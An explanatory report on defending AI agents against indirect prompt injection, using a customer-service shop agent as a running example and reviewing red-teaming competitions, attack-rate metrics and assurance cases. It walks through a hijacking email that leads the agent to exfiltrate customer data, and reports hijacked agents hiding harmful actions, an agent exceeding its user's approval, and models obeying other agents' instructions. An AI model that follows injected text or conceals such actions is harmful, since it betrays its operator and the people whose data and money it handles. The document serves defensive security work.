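# Securing AI agents before production use: staged mitigations and the evidence for each

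## How an AI agent is hijacked, and how the risk is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions over several steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is complete or it needs a person's input. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as sending an email or querying a database. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model works from next.

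The security problem arises because much of what the tools return (emails, web pages, shared documents) comes from strangers, who can write instructions into it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

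### The operator, and what it controls

The operator is the organisation that builds or configures an agent on someone else's model and puts it to use. Anthropic divides an agent into four components: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and limits under which the model runs; the tools; and the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in together with the files, websites and systems it can reach. An operator can choose the model but has little say in how its developer trained it.

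The operator can largely configure the harness, tools and environment, even when it buys them from others. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats the providers of tools and harnesses as a separate party and lists measures that whoever deploys the agent can still take: running it in an isolated environment, giving it the least access it needs, watching for anomalous behaviour, checking inputs and outputs, and keeping audit logs. None of these measures requires access to the model's internals. The operator also can't leave them to the model's developer because, as Anthropic points out, a well-trained model can still be exploited through an overly permissive tool or a badly configured harness.

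Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle customer-service email without staff involvement. The agent can read incoming email, look up orders, send replies and issue refunds. The shop's instructions tell it to refund goods that arrived damaged and to answer everything else politely. When a customer writes that a kettle came with a cracked lid, the agent reads the email, looks up the order to confirm the delivery date and price, issues the refund and replies.

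The national agencies describe a similar system, an agent that triages support tickets and retrieves account information. In their scenario, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An attacker may need only an email to hijack the shop's agent.

### One injection, step by step

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it sits hidden in content that the agent reads. The indirect kind also goes by the name of agent hijacking, for instance in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation). An attack on the shop could run like this:

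1. The attacker sends an email to the support address. Most of it reads as an ordinary complaint. One passage addresses the agent and tells it to look up other customers' orders and mail their names and addresses to an outside account.
2. The agent calls its email tool. The harness places the whole message in the model's input, alongside the shop's own instructions.
3. The model generates its next step from all of that text together. If the attack works, the next step is an order look-up that nobody at the shop asked for.
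4. The harness runs the look-up, because the agent has the right to look up orders. The result comes back, and the model writes another tool call, this time to send an email with the data in it.
5. The agent answers the complaint in the usual tone and moves on to the next message.

The attacker needed no password and no flaw in the shop's software. The log shows only actions that the agent is allowed to take, under the agent's own identity, so the record looks legitimate. In the tests in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an attack must also be concealed to succeed. Users tend to see only an agent's final response, and the full history of tool calls is usually too long for a person to inspect. When an agent handles a support inbox, there may be no one checking even the final response.

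The injection in the email is indirect because the email reaches the model as the output of a tool, as a web page or a file would, and the agent is working for the shop rather than the sender. If the shop put the same agent behind a chat window and a visitor typed the same words there, the injection would be direct.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Hijacking an AI agent resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command.

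David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that no such cure exists for language models. A database engine treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. Current agents generally need the developer's trusted instructions and the outside data in a single input, as CAISI also notes. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to prioritize instructions from the right source. In David C's account, both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make, and he concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

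He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead, an old computer security term for a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the operator should plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the shop's case, the attacker could reach every order record and the refund budget.

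The argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed, and training does affect that rate. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that models differed sharply in how many attacks got through, though attackers compromised every model at least once. An operator can therefore lower the probability of a successful attack and limit its consequences.

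### Where the operator can intervene

Operators have four measures, and they act at different points in the loop.

Permission scoping limits which tools, data, arguments and network destinations the agent can use. The operator sets the limits before the agent reads any email, and software outside the model enforces them at each tool call. If the shop restricted look-ups to orders that belong to the sender of the email, the attack above would fail at its fourth step because the harness would refuse the look-up, whatever the model generated.

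A confirmation step sits between a tool call and its execution. For example, if the agent requests a refund, a staff member must approve it before any money moves.

Guardrails are components outside the agent's model that inspect inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them before they take effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and, in some products, a separate classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

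Monitoring means recording and reviewing what the agent does in order to detect and stop a compromise. It runs throughout the loop and continues after a task ends. David C recommends logging failed tool calls in particular, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early failures may reveal it.

### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers use several units for it, and the same tests can produce very different rates depending on the unit.

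| Rate | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Successful attempts | All attempts |
| Per session | Successful interactions | All sessions between an attacker and the agent |
| Per scenario | Scenarios with at least one success | All scenarios in the test |
| Breach rate | Actual compromises of a deployed agent | Time in service, or messages handled |

An attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition behind the study by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The researchers calculated the published rates by dividing successes by all attempts, whether submitted or not. The overall rate would have been about four times as high if they had counted only submissions.

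A session can contain many messages, so an attack over several turns can still count as one session. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute. The paper calculates its headline rate per session and also gives the share of forbidden behaviours that attacks elicited within 1, 10 and 100 queries.

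Dziemian and colleagues define a scenario by a harmless user task, a place where the attacker can insert text, a target action and criteria for success. In the shop example, the user might ask the agent to answer the morning's mail, and the attacker might use the body of one email to request a refund on an order that doesn't qualify. The attack succeeds if the refund goes through. The scenario-level rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Anthropic allows 200 attempts per scenario in its coding tests and 10 in its browser tests, so the scenario-level figures from the two are not comparable.

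Suppose a test makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 40 of the 8,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 0.5%, but the scenario-level rate, the share of scenarios with at least one success, depends on where the successes occur. If all 40 are in one scenario, the scenario-level rate is 2.5%, and the operator has one specific weakness to fix. If each is in a different scenario, the rate is 100%, and an attacker who keeps trying can reach the goal in every scenario.

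Unlike the success rate per attempt, the breach rate depends on how often anyone attacks, which laboratory tests don't measure. If 1% of attempts succeed, a shop that receives 5 malicious emails a month should expect a compromise about once every 20 months, and a shop that receives 500 should expect five a month.

Test conditions also differ from real ones, mostly in the attacker's favour. Participants in the competition saw the conversation before the injection point and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. Calling them an upper bound seems a little generous to the models. The rates average over participants of very uneven skill, and a small number of them contributed disproportionately, so a skilled attacker could do better than the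 average suggests. A real attacker can also reach many agents with one text because, as Anthropic observes, a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

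1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at around 300. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to under 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%. An attacker can therefore offset a tenfold reduction in p by sending ten times as many emails, which takes little effort.

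The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. When CAISI repeated attacks on five injected tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts practically 100%. This is probably because 57% was an average over tasks with very different rates, and an attack that works on a given task only once in a thousand tries will probably still fail 25 times in a row. The formula is safest for one kind of attack on one scenario. It can also underestimate the risk, since an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the hundredth try than on the first.

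### Static and adaptive tests

The two main kinds of test are static and adaptive. A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises each attempt based on how the defended system responded. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a fixed list is not enough because it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but is still weak against the next one.

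A test's name doesn't always show whether it is static or adaptive. A live competition is adaptive, but if its organisers save the winning attacks and replay them against next year's model, those attacks form a static test. Anthropic's coding tests fall in between. They use an automated attacker, built by Gray Swan, that improves itself against earlier models and then uses those attacks on the newest model in the same scenarios. This is a harder test than a fixed public list of attacks, but the attacker hasn't adapted to the model being tested. An operator reading a low attack success rate should find out what the attacker could see and whether it could use that knowledge to try again.

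### AgentDojo

Many published figures on defences come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own tools, dummy data and two lists of tasks. User tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and injection tasks are the attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

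The environment pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace setting has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. Across all four settings, the first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which make 629 cases. In each case, the attack text is somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After the run, a program checks the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the agent carried out the injected task, such as sending money or a message. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

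Usefulness and security are measured separately. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly despite the injection and without harmful side effects. Either of the first two scores is misleading on its own. For example, the shop could eliminate refund fraud by having the agent refuse every refund, but the agent would then be unable to give customers legitimate refunds.

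AgentDojo remains in wide use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it has over 900 combinations of tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs it on 13 models from six providers. CAISI fixed bugs in it and added more serious attacker goals, including running a program from an untrusted address and stealing a user's files in bulk. It has limits that matter for an agent like the shop's. It normally scores an attack on a single attempt. The original version also gives the agent one task at a time, so it can't test what happens when an injection has no effect until a later task in a long-running session gives the agent the tool the injection needs.

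## How quickly agents are compromised under attack

The largest body of evidence on hijacked agents comes from two public competitions in which Gray Swan offered prizes for attacks on agents built on leading models. Attackers compromised every model in both. Developers have since greatly improved their models, but a model's score still depends heavily on who attacks it, through which tool and how many times.

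### The 2025 competition

For four weeks in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make AI agents break their deployment rules. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings and saw each response immediately, so they could revise an attack and retry. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes. Some attacks aimed to trigger harmful tool calls, such as looking up another patient's medical records. Others aimed only to make the model write something prohibited, such as malicious code.

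The same data give three different attack success rates, depending on what is counted. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%. The paper's headline rate, which counts sessions, is 12.7%. The rate is 100% when counting whether participants got each model to commit each forbidden behaviour at least once.

The per-session and per-attempt rates differ because a session usually contained several attempts. If each successful session had one success, there were roughly 490,000 sessions, averaging just under four attempts each. The 100% figure is largely a product of volume. Spread evenly, 1.8 million attempts come to almost 1,900 for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour, and at 3.4% per attempt, few combinations would avoid a successful attack. The per-attempt rate is the most useful of the three for an agent that will face a handful of attacks, but if strangers can probe the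 agent all day, the operator should plan around the 100%.

Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, the category closest to the shop's fear of a fraudulent refund, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own route of attack, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but that choice probably doesn't explain all of a nearly ninefold difference. A model's good record against hostile users in a chat window is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle hostile emails.

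After the competition, the researchers selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and 10 to 100 queries did so for nearly all of them. These rates are far higher than the live rate of 3.4% because every replayed attack had already worked on some model, whereas the live rate includes failed attempts. The replay rates therefore apply to an attacker who already has a collection of effective attacks. The attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

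These results no longer describe the leading models. By mid-2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting scores on the replayed set because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the test no longer distinguished one from the next.

### The 2026 competition

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a second competition, which tested only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. That rate is close to the per-attempt figure for 2025, but the two competitions used different models, scenarios and success criteria, so the similarity doesn't mean that nothing had improved.

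Success rates varied widely by model, with attackers succeeding in 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

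The rate also varied with the kind of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that call tools through text, as the shop's does, 3.13% against agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% against coding agents. The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios, adapted from real transcripts, may have resembled developers' safety training material. Some models departed from the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much weaker when operating a computer (16.2%) than when calling tools (8.9%), and Opus 4.5 was slightly weaker when operating a computer.

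More capable models are not reliably more robust to attack. Across 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), and it could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on that test, yet attackers succeeded against them at rates of 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones tended to be more robust. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the three Claude models, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. The researchers think a developer's training recipe matters more than capability, which fits these figures. Operators therefore need the measured rate for the specific model they plan to use.

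### Concealment

To succeed in the 2026 competition, an attack normally had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without revealing the injection or the action in its final response. A program checked for the action, and a language model graded the response on criteria that always included this concealment. The organisers used both checks in 32 of the 41 scenarios they wrote.

This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final response also passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 passed the second check in 23.7% of the cases where it carried out the harmful action, so its published rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts.

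The relevant figure depends on whether anyone reads the agent's final message. Someone who asked an assistant to sort their mail may notice an odd remark in the summary and stop using the assistant. The shop's support agent has no such reader, so an attacker gains nothing from concealment, and the relevant rates for the shop are the 2% and the 16%.

Operators also cannot rely on a robust model to disclose the harmful actions it does take. Among the models that seldom took harmful actions, the share of those actions that also passed the second check ranged from 24% to 46%, with no consistent pattern across developers. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to hijack than the older Nova 1 Premier, but successful hijackings of it were somewhat more likely to stay hidden.

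### Attacks that work on several models

Attackers can often reuse attacks that have already worked. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two others. About half worked on the weakest models (53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% on Nova 1 Premier), compared with 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

Attacks that had beaten a strong model transferred best. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

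Using a lesser-known model, or running two different models side by side, protects an operator less than it might expect, because an attack that works on one model may also work on another.

The asymmetry also limits what an operator can learn from public attack collections. The researchers publicly released 95 attacks aimed at Qwen3 VL, chosen because they had failed on every closed model in the study. That was a responsible choice, but an operator who runs them against an agent built on one of those closed models should expect almost none to succeed, whatever the agent's real weaknesses. A failed replay is also weak evidence of security because many of the attacks didn't work reliably even when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally compromised.

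### Stronger attackers than the participants

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because participants knew things that a real attacker would have to find out, such as which email to name. But participants also worked under limits that a real attacker might not face. They controlled only a fixed portion of one document, couldn't see the full definitions of the agent's tools, and couldn't follow up after the agent responded.

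Those attackers were human, and an automated attacker can succeed far more often. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that OpenAI trained by having it repeatedly attack a group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. OpenAI then built a copy of the competition's environment and compared GPT-Red with human attackers on the same target, its model GPT-5.1. Humans found a working attack in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red found one in 84%, although it had not trained on those scenarios.

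The post doesn't say how many attempts GPT-Red or the humans made, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it tried more times. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red internal, and few attackers could afford to train an equivalent. Even so, GPT-5.1 was clearly much more vulnerable than the human result showed. An attack success rate from a public competition reflects a certain amount of human effort, and it will rise if attackers get better tools.

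### Scores in mid-2026

Gray Swan has continued to run competitions, and developers now use the attacks from them to test new models. The set from the first quarter of 2026 has 28 new scenarios. In each, the attacker aims at something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers, and it contains 1,130 attacks that had proved able to transfer between models. Anthropic reported these results in July 2026:

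| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and its models took the first four places. It tested them without additional safeguards but reached competitors' models through public endpoints, which may have had safeguards switched on, so this choice doesn't favour Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lends the comparison some support. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 27.0% within 15 attempts, worse than the figure Anthropic published, on a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks from the first two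 quarters of the year. The large gap between developers is probably real, but a difference as small as 2.0% versus 2.6% is not enough to base a choice on.

On the larger set, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had a rate of 8.5%, about a third of Sol's. OpenAI measured Astra with safeguards enabled, and the larger set seems to be harder, since Sol did worse on it. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore aren't directly comparable.

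A developer's own tests can give different results. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna does slightly better than the other two here but far worse on the Gray Swan set. The units differ, which could account for part of the reversal. A likelier reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and then to generate the tests. On the same kind of test, Astra's failure rate fell to 0.21%. These are improvements against one attacker, so an operator choosing a model should give more weight to attacks that the developer did not help create.

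Even for a single model, a low attack success rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts when it worked as a coding agent and in 29.7% when it browsed the web. The coding tests used an automated attacker and the browser tests used professional red-teamers, so the two rates don't isolate the effect of the setting.

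Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, has no consistent effect on how often attacks succeed. It cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

Who an instruction appears to come from may also matter. OpenAI showed agents a simulated message board containing improper instructions that seemed to come from other agents. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate ordinary risk, but it is far higher than Sol's rate of a few per cent on injected text in other tests.

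### What fifteen attempts add

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, assumes independent attempts and overestimates Sol's compromise rate in the new scores. A single attempt compromised Sol 3.1% of the time, so the formula predicts a rate of 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%, for 15 attempts. The observed rate was 20.0%.

Other published results are also lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan test. VentureBeat reports another such result, for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, from the system card that Anthropic published in February 2026.

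| Model and source | Rate at one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

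As with CAISI's repeated attacks, the likely reason is that p is an average over scenarios that differ a lot. In an extreme case, all of Sol's failures would fall in 6 of the 28 scenarios and the other 22 would be immune. Attacks in those six would have to succeed about 14.5% of the time to produce an average of 3.1%. Fifteen attempts would then break each of the six with a probability of about 90%, and the average over all 28 would be about 19%, close to what Anthropic observed. Real scenarios won't divide so neatly, but any uneven spread makes the result lower than it would be if every scenario had the same success rate.

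The shortfall offers an operator little reassurance, because the average understates the danger in the weak scenarios. In the example, an attacker with 15 tries at one of the six weak scenarios would almost certainly get through, even though the headline figure is 20%. If reading an email's body and then issuing a refund is one of the weak combinations, the shop has a serious problem that the average doesn't reflect. Replaying a set of attacks also can't account for what an attacker learns from a failed attempt.

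### Attacks on deployed agents

Much less evidence comes from agents in actual use. Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations against production systems, many by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, as proof that indirect injection works outside the laboratory. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how common it is.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. Andon Labs had built the agent and given it authority over prices, stock and orders. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy of the agent, on which it could try attacks and see the resulting tool calls. GPT-Red then sent the attacks that worked to the live agent. According to OpenAI, it achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item to $0.50, having the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling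 another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it published the account.

This was a planned exercise with a cooperative owner, not a real crime, but the agent was live and had similar powers to the shop's agent. Anthropic argues that real attackers are worse off than its test attackers because they don't know the target deployment and because repeated attempts make detection more likely. GPT-Red avoided both problems by practising on a copy, where failed attempts leave no trace in the operator's logs. An outsider would rarely have such an accurate copy, although an agent built from a widely sold product with its default settings may be easy enough to reproduce.

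The agent's owner had also set a minimum price of $0.50 on the vending machine in advance. The hijacked agent sold at that price and no lower, which kept the owner from losing the full value of each item.

Futurism's *Agent Grift* describes a cruder attack that worked against OpenAI's Atlas browser on the day OpenAI announced it. An outside security researcher hid an instruction in pale grey text in an online document. When asked to analyse the page, ChatGPT printed a slogan chosen by the researcher instead of a summary. The news site The Register reproduced the result. Nobody lost data or money, and making a model print a phrase is much easier than making it send a payment.

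### From attack rates to breach rates

Estimating a breach rate from these results requires a guess at how many attacks arrive. If 3 of the shop's emails each month are hostile and as well made as those in the Gray Swan set, the shop should expect a compromise about once in 14 years at Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, or about once every 11 months at Sol's 3.1%. With 300 hostile emails a month, the same rates give one compromise every seven weeks for Opus 5 and about nine a month for Sol. Choosing the more robust model is well worthwhile because it reduces the expected number of compromises by a factor of about 15, but a wrong guess about the number of attacks can easily change the estimate by more than that.

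The single-attempt rate is also only a rough estimate of how often a real hostile email would succeed. Most hostile emails will be weaker than the test attacks, which experts wrote for prize money and researchers then selected for their strength. This lowers the true rate. But a test counts only one specified action as a success, while a real attacker could benefit from a refund, a list of addresses or a redirected parcel. An agent that resists each of these fairly well is still more exposed than its rate for any one of them suggests. Attackers will also tend to target agents that can move money and that they have already seen fail.

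An operator's own incident count is an unreliable measure of how quickly its agents are compromised, because a compromise can be concealed. If a hijacked agent completes the customer's request, reports nothing unusual and logs only permitted actions, the operator will record no incident. Several months without a recorded incident could mean that attacks failed, that nobody tried, or that attacks succeeded unnoticed. The operator can't tell which unless it can detect compromises without relying on the agent's own account.

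## Deciding what the agent must never do, and what evidence would show it

No model tested so far resists every prompt injection, so before choosing defences, an operator has to decide which outcomes it can't accept and what evidence would convince it that they won't happen. Nobody can judge a defence without knowing which loss it should prevent.

### What the agent can reach, and who can write to it

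The work starts with an inventory of the agent's data, its tools and its sources of outside content. The shop's would look something like this:

| Part of the system | Who can put text there | Worst use by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone | Delivering the injection |
| Order records | Customers, through delivery notes and gift messages | Copying every customer's name and address |
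| Outgoing email | The agent | Sending data out, or phishing customers from the shop's own address |
| Refunds | The agent | Emptying the refund budget |

Any field that a stranger can fill in counts as outside content, even if it sits in the shop's own database. A customer types the delivery note in an order record, and the agent reads it with everything else, but staff think of these records as internal because of where they are stored. Tools can also be a source of outside content. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

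An agent can usually leak data in more ways than its list of tools suggests. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that it can do so by requesting a web address, loading an image or giving someone a link to click. If the shop's replies can contain links or images, those belong in the inventory too.

The most likely attacker here is a customer with a real order who wants a refund for goods that arrived intact. He has no interest in other customers' addresses, but a data thief would want them in bulk. The Australian Signals Directorate describes attackers whom an operator could easily overlook. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks a software-patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider isn't in the privileged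 IT group. In another, someone compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The shop's agent looks up orders with the shop's credentials, but at the request of whoever sent the email. The inventory should record both whose credentials the agent uses and whose requests it acts on.

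### Losses, with and without an attacker

For this analysis, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst lists the losses that the organisation can't accept, then works back to the actions that could cause them. For each action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the system takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong moment, or stops too early or too late. For refunds, the harmful cases include paying a claim that doesn't qualify, failing to pay a refund that is due, and issuing a refund before anyone has checked the order.

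It is useful that none of the questions mentions an attacker, because an agent can cause the same losses without one. In a case the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described in August, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it.

The shop's list of unacceptable losses could be short:

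- One customer's personal data reaches someone else.
- Improper refunds exceed £200 in a day.
- Customers receive a message from the shop's address that an attacker wrote.
- Staff can't reconstruct what the agent did.

Only the refund loss has a figure, because the shop can tolerate a few bad refunds but can't recall a list of addresses once it has leaked. Human staff already approve some dishonest claims, so a rule that the agent must never pay one would hold it to a standard the staff don't meet. A customer can also lie about a cracked lid without using prompt injection.

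The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to give agents explicit "do-not-do" rules, along with constraints that the agents cannot override. Rules in an agent's instructions do not reliably prevent forbidden behaviour on their own. In the 2025 competition, participants got every model to commit every forbidden behaviour at least once.

### Turning a loss into a claim that someone can test

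"The agent resists prompt injection" is a poor claim because no finite set of attacks could confirm it, and the competition results are evidence against it for every model.

David C's worst case, in which an attacker directly controls the tools, suggests a better kind of claim, one that stays true whatever the model writes. An example is that while the agent handles an email, no look-up returns an order that belongs to anyone except the sender. A tester can check this without any attack text by sending look-ups for other people's orders straight to the harness and seeing whether it refuses them. The result should still hold if the model changes. The minimum price on OpenAI's office vending machine was a limit of this kind, and it held after the attacker had hijacked the agent.

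The shop can't make such a firm claim about some losses. For example, whether a reply misleads a customer depends on its wording, which the model chooses. For these losses, the shop can claim only that attacks rarely succeed, and it has to set a pass mark before it tests.

### A short assurance case for the shop

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. The practice comes from safety engineering, where the builders of a railway or a nuclear plant may have to persuade a regulator that it is safe before they can operate it. An assurance case has four parts. The claim states what must be true, the evidence is what somebody has observed, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The fourth part, which a compliance checklist usually leaves out, is the remaining doubt, a list of the ways the claim could still be false.

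Here is a case for two of the shop's losses. The evidence row lists what the shop would have to produce before launch.

| | Customer data | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A hijacked agent can't send one customer's data to another person. | A hijacked agent can't pay out more than £200 a day without staff approval. |
| Argument | Software outside the model limits look-ups to the sender's own orders and sends replies only to the email address on the order. Each email gets a fresh session, so nothing carries over. | The refund tool pays only the card used for the order, never more than the price, and stops at £200 a day. |
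| Evidence | A code review. Direct look-ups for other customers' orders, all refused. Attack emails sent to a copy of the agent with invented customers. | Direct requests for more than the price, for the same order twice and for sums over the daily limit, all refused. |
| Remaining doubt | Gift orders contain a second person's address. An attacker may control a customer's mailbox. An update could remove the check. | A patient attacker could take £200 every day. The limit could also hold up honest refunds. |

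Writing out the doubts has already exposed a fault in the £200 daily limit. An attacker could take £6,000 in 30 days and the refund claim would still be true, so the shop also needs a monthly limit or someone to check the refunds each morning.

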